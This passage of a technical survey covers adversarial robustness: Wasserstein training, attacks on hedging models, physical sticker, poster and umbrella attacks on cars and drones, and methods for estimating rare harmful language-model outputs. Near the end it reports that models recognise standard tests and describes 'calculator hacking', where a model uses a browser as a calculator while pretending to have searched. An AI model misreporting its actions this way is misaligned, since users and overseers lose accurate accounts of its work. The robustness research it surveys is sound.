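Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to statistical error, meaning that the training images are a random sample and may contain too few of some difficult kinds. Their reweighting method first moves the images as Wasserstein training does, then gives more weight to those with the highest loss. A limit of 0.1 on the Kullback-Leibler divergence restricts how uneven the weights can become. For example, with only two images, the harder one could get at most 71% of the weight.

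Reweighting roughly halves the fall, but the best network it produces is slightly less robust than the best from either of the other methods. A larger network showed the same pattern: the best accuracy was 53.9% with reweighting and 55.8% with plain Wasserstein training. Early stopping, which Rice and colleagues had found to work well for PGD training, would therefore still give a more robust network than reweighting.

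Liu and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the reweighted training loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss. The guarantee depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible images. With 50,000 training images and the settings in the experiments, it is meaningful only if about 900 balls of radius 0.016 are enough to cover the space. Liu and colleagues argue that real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results.

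### Hedging against uncertain markets

Finance is a more natural application for these attacks, because the danger there is that the model of the market is wrong, rather than that someone alters the inputs. A bank that sells an option can reduce its risk by trading the underlying share as the price moves. In deep hedging, a neural network trained on simulated price paths chooses these trades. If real prices follow a somewhat different distribution, the strategy may lose money.

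*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) attacks deep hedging strategies with a budget shared across price paths. The attack adjusts both the direction in which each path changes and its share of the budget. On a standard market model with changing volatility, an attack radius of 0.1 raised the hedging loss from 1.93 to 2.47, and a radius of 0.5 raised it to about 8.

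They then trained strategies on a mix of clean and attacked paths. The benefit was largest when data were scarce, as the statistical argument implies, since a small sample is likely to be further from the true distribution. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on new paths was 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training, and the worst strategy had a loss of 3.60 instead of 10.62. With 100,000 paths, the two methods were almost equal at about 1.95. The pattern was similar when the market model's parameters differed from those in training by up to 10%.

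The test on real prices is weaker evidence. He and colleagues used one price path for each of five large companies, starting on 9 March 2020, when markets were falling sharply. When the simulated training data came from a model with fixed parameters, adversarial training improved the results for all five companies. When the training data already covered a range of parameters, it improved the results for three and made them slightly worse for two.

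### Who can share a budget

Few real attackers can share one budget for changes across all inputs, as the distributional threat model allows. When somebody puts a sticker on a road sign, the size of the change they can make doesn't depend on how easy other signs were to attack. A shared budget is more realistic for an attacker who controls a whole stream of inputs and wants to keep average changes small, such as a spammer paying for edits to thousands of messages. Even then, the attacker would need to know which inputs are close to the decision boundary.

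The shared limit also permits very large changes to individual images. With 10,000 test images and a root-mean-square limit of 8/255 (order 2), an attacker could replace nine images completely and leave the rest unchanged. If the limit applied to the mean change instead (order 1), the attacker could replace 313. Labels stay fixed, so a model would be marked wrong for failing to recognise an object that the picture no longer shows. Replaced images make up only 0.1% of the test at order 2, but moderate changes can cause the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues had already found changes within 8/255 that made the original object unrecognisable, and a shared limit lets many images change by more than that.

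These objections count against using the measure to model attackers. They matter less if the aim is to guard against later inputs differing from the training data, because that can happen without anyone coordinating it.

### Choosing the radius

The argument from later inputs depends on the true distribution lying within the ball around the training sample. The worst-case loss over the ball is then at least the true expected loss, so a model with a low worst-case loss will also do well on new data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends this guarantee to a radius that a program predicts from the data. If the predicted radius is large enough 95% of the time, the guarantee holds at least 95% of the time.

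It is hard to know how large the radius has to be. In general, the bound on the distance between a sample of $N$ images and the true distribution shrinks only as $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For images with 3,072 pixel values, halving the bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. With the 26 dimensions that Liu and colleagues cite, it would still take about 67 million times as many.

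Infinite order requires an even larger radius, because the radius has to cover the distance to the most unusual input, however rare it is. At order 1, a rare input has little effect on the average distance. Selvi and colleagues cite the need for very large radii as one reason ordinary adversarial training offers weak guarantees on new data, and they use order 1 instead.

Developers can pick a smaller radius by testing several on held-out data, but they lose the proof. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes this point about any radius chosen by rule of thumb, and shows how conformal prediction, a method that sets error margins from past errors, can suggest a sensible starting value, though not a certified one. He and colleagues report that their hedging results are sensitive to the radius and that the best value may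 differ between market models.

Selvi and colleagues keep the ball's radius but draw a second ball around another dataset, such as generated images or records from a different region, and guard only against distributions that lie in both. The guarantee still holds if the true distribution is in the overlap. Ensuring that it is requires an estimate of how far the second dataset's source is from the true distribution. Their method applies to logistic regression, a linear classifier, and even there the exact problem is NP-hard, so they solve an approximation.

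Some proofs avoid the dependence on dimension. Bai and colleagues cite one that bounds the loss on new data directly, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. It assumes that extreme inputs are rare and that the slope of the loss is bounded, so for ordinary deep networks it relies on the same loose slope bounds as Lipschitz certificates.

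## Evidence from systems in use

The pointwise, probabilistic and distributional measures each rest on an assumption about how a model's inputs will change. Field evidence could show which assumption fits a given system, for instance whether a car's camera mostly has to deal with glare and dirt or with deliberately altered road signs. Most published evidence comes from researchers' own attacks on systems, so it shows which attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

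### Laboratory demonstrations

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack that put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to every laboratory image and to 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Three months later came a rebuttal, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), about detectors, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene, whereas a classifier only has to name the object in a picture. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the best detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs.

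Later attacks fooled detectors too. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a printed patch by using a phone to film a pedestrian from inside an approaching car. The detector missed the pedestrian completely when they held a sheet of paper with the patch on it, but found them with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, which rules out the paper itself as the cause.

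In tests like these, the researchers choose the model and often the camera. In the physical test in *Beyond Crash* (2026), a Donkey Car, which is a small model vehicle, followed another model vehicle with a phone screen on its rear. A full-size car also tracks objects over time, plans a route and controls its speed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete driving system.

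### Tests on commercial products

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars in general, using four recent models from leading brands. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, and computed each one against two public detectors. They then drove each car towards the sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, on a car park roof on sunny afternoons.

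Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, while the other 28 failed every run. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Three runs per combination is a small sample, since an attack that works 60% of the time has about a 1 in 16 chance of failing all three.

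Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of them, so the true share may be much smaller.

They also found that three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for a single second, kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, each independent of the others. An attack that hides a sign with a probability of 90% at each moment works at all ten only 35% of the time, but one that fakes a sign with a probability of 10% at each moment works at least once 65% of the time.

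However, memory does not explain the pattern of failures. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the only car the attacks fooled has memory.

Attacks that use fake signs have succeeded more often. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design posters that cars detect as traffic signs. In road tests on two commercial cars, with ten drives per scenario on a sunny afternoon, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the sign appeared on the car's display, and the tests did not measure whether the car braked.

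The researchers also filmed the posters from up to 30 metres away and ran their own detector on the video. It detected a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a 5 km/h speed limit sign, the rate was at least 96.6% in all three conditions. The posters were 60 centimetres square and plainly visible, but only 21% of people in a user study took the fake stop sign for a real one.

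Drones that follow a person are also vulnerable. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed patterns on umbrellas that make a drone's tracking software lock onto a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as if the person were moving away. In tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, the best patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, but someone carried the drone by hand instead of letting it fly.

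They then tested three commercial drones without that knowledge, in ten flights each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these products.

### A mixture of worst case and probability

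Someone who makes a poster or an umbrella chooses the pattern once. Distance, light and camera angle then vary in ways the attacker cannot control. For this kind of attack, the relevant quantity is

$$\max_{a\in A}\;\Pr_{t\sim\omega}\big[\,f(t(x,a))\ne y\,\big],$$

where $a$ is the object the attacker makes, $A$ is the set of objects they could make, and $t$ stands for the viewing conditions, drawn from a distribution $\omega$. The choice of object is a worst case, while the viewing conditions call for a probability.

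The usual benchmarks are poor measures of robustness to both physical attacks and natural changes in viewing conditions. A poster changes pixels by far more than the usual benchmark limit of 8/255, and an attacker at the roadside cannot set a camera's individual pixel values. Independent pixel noise is also a poor model of dusk or a sharp viewing angle. Some disturbances occur without an attacker, such as the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, which *PaniCar* (2025) treats as a threat to driver-assistance systems.

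### What real attackers do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that few real attackers have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, as the early work on spam filters assumed. The paper therefore asked anyone who studies attacks under a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a real attacker bound by those rules.

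*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises a joint academic and industry study, led by Apruzzese, that could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) also reports that actual adversaries use simple methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack without malice, so it is unclear who would do so maliciously.

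Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, show why gradients may be of little use in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders have neither the model's weights nor a way to query it, and that many features of network traffic cannot vary independently. It also says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients for this purpose, but it relies on Apruzzese's group for that claim and not on a new search.

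The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A successful attacker has no reason to publish, and the victim may see only a wrong answer. Attackers may also change their methods once simple ones stop working.

Small-norm tests can be defended as a minimum standard for models that accept uploaded image files. An attacker who may upload any file can also make a tiny change to an image, so a model that fails within 8/255 fails against that attacker too. This defence does not apply to roadside attacks, where the attacker cannot make tiny pixel-by-pixel changes. Passing the test does not show that a model resists larger changes in either case.

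Small-norm tests are also useful for studying models. The experiments on non-robust features needed changes small enough to leave the visible object intact, regardless of whether a real attacker would make them. Gilmer and colleagues' demand for a realistic example applies only to research that claims a security purpose.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

For language models, the probabilistic question is often easier to pose, because developers have records of real prompts and don't have to invent a noise distribution. The difficulty is that a system with very many users can fail regularly even if each use is very unlikely to go wrong. If each of $N$ independent uses fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

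$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

With $p$ equal to one in a million:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A test of 10,000 uses would therefore probably find no failures, while ten million uses would almost certainly produce at least one. The formula assumes that uses are independent. If instead one prompt in a million always fails and users send every prompt 1,000 times, ten million uses contain only 10,000 different prompts. The chance of any failure then falls to 1%, but a prompt that fails would do so all 1,000 times.

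Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The first column of figures counts the requests that got a harmful answer when the model answered once, always picking the most likely next word. The second counts those that got at least one harmful answer among 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

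| Model | One answer (%) | 10,000 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. The large differences between models suggest that false alarms do not account for all of the results, but the exact percentages are reliable only if the judge's error rate is very low.

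### Estimating rare outputs

Ten thousand answers per prompt is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a modified model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweighted them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Small, harmless changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar ones.

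The method fails if the modified model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that a few answers then get enormous weights and the estimate can collapse. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

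Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a narrower question in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a small model rank one particular token (a word or part of a word) first. One of their methods searches for prompts that produce this ranking. Another splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns $n$ prompts into $n^2$ artificial cases. The search method had the lower average error in their published results.

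That ranking depended on a correction that testers could not make in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the comparison first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which were known from about four billion samples. Without this step, the search often returned zero for the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

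Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations. Splitting gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average than those from recombination, which tended to be too high, but splitting's estimates varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the distribution fitted to the activations missed rare values. Recombination did better under a score that penalises underestimates heavily, so the choice of method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates do more harm. All the tests used transformers with one to four layers, far smaller than commercial models.

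### Forecasting the worst prompts

Instead of estimating one probability, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx \alpha + \beta\log n ,$$

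fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts, and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-3}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the line predicts about 3% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 18% for the riskiest in 100,000.

In tests on dangerous requests, forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The method's forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output in a whole deployment had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

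Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source, and their largest deployments had only 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining risk as the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts.

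They trace such errors to two assumptions that may not hold, that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set includes examples of any rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. If common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no forecasting formula can make up for missing examples. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3.

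The choice of prompts matters as much for language models as the choice of noise did for images. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that each of 12 models consumes extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates vary substantially with both the model and the source of the prompts.

### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model behaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had begun using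 the method before releases (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

Using real conversations also reduces the problem that models can recognise ordinary tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it, mainly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors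 to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked.

Simulation still can't reliably find very rare failures. If one conversation in ten million ends in catastrophe, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a catastrophe.

### Gaps in the field evidence

Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of attempts or uses. The studies of cars and drones give the number of trials they ran, but not how often drivers pass altered signs or how many attacks fail unnoticed. Williams and colleagues report rates in real use, but they left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

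Disclosure is also limited. Wang and colleagues name five car models and say they tested four, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which. The DiffSign paper also withholds the brands. Other groups therefore cannot easily repeat these tests or check whether a software update fixed the problem. OpenAI's conversations are private, and forecasts from an older public collection were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own data.

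A controlled comparison would give two versions of a product the same inputs and change only the model. Deployment simulation comes close to this for language models. Raw usage data do not provide a controlled comparison, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between releases, and OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions over the same period. The tests on cars and drones did not compare differently trained versions of the same product, so they cannot show whether a network with higher robust accuracy, or fewer errors under noise, fails less often in use.
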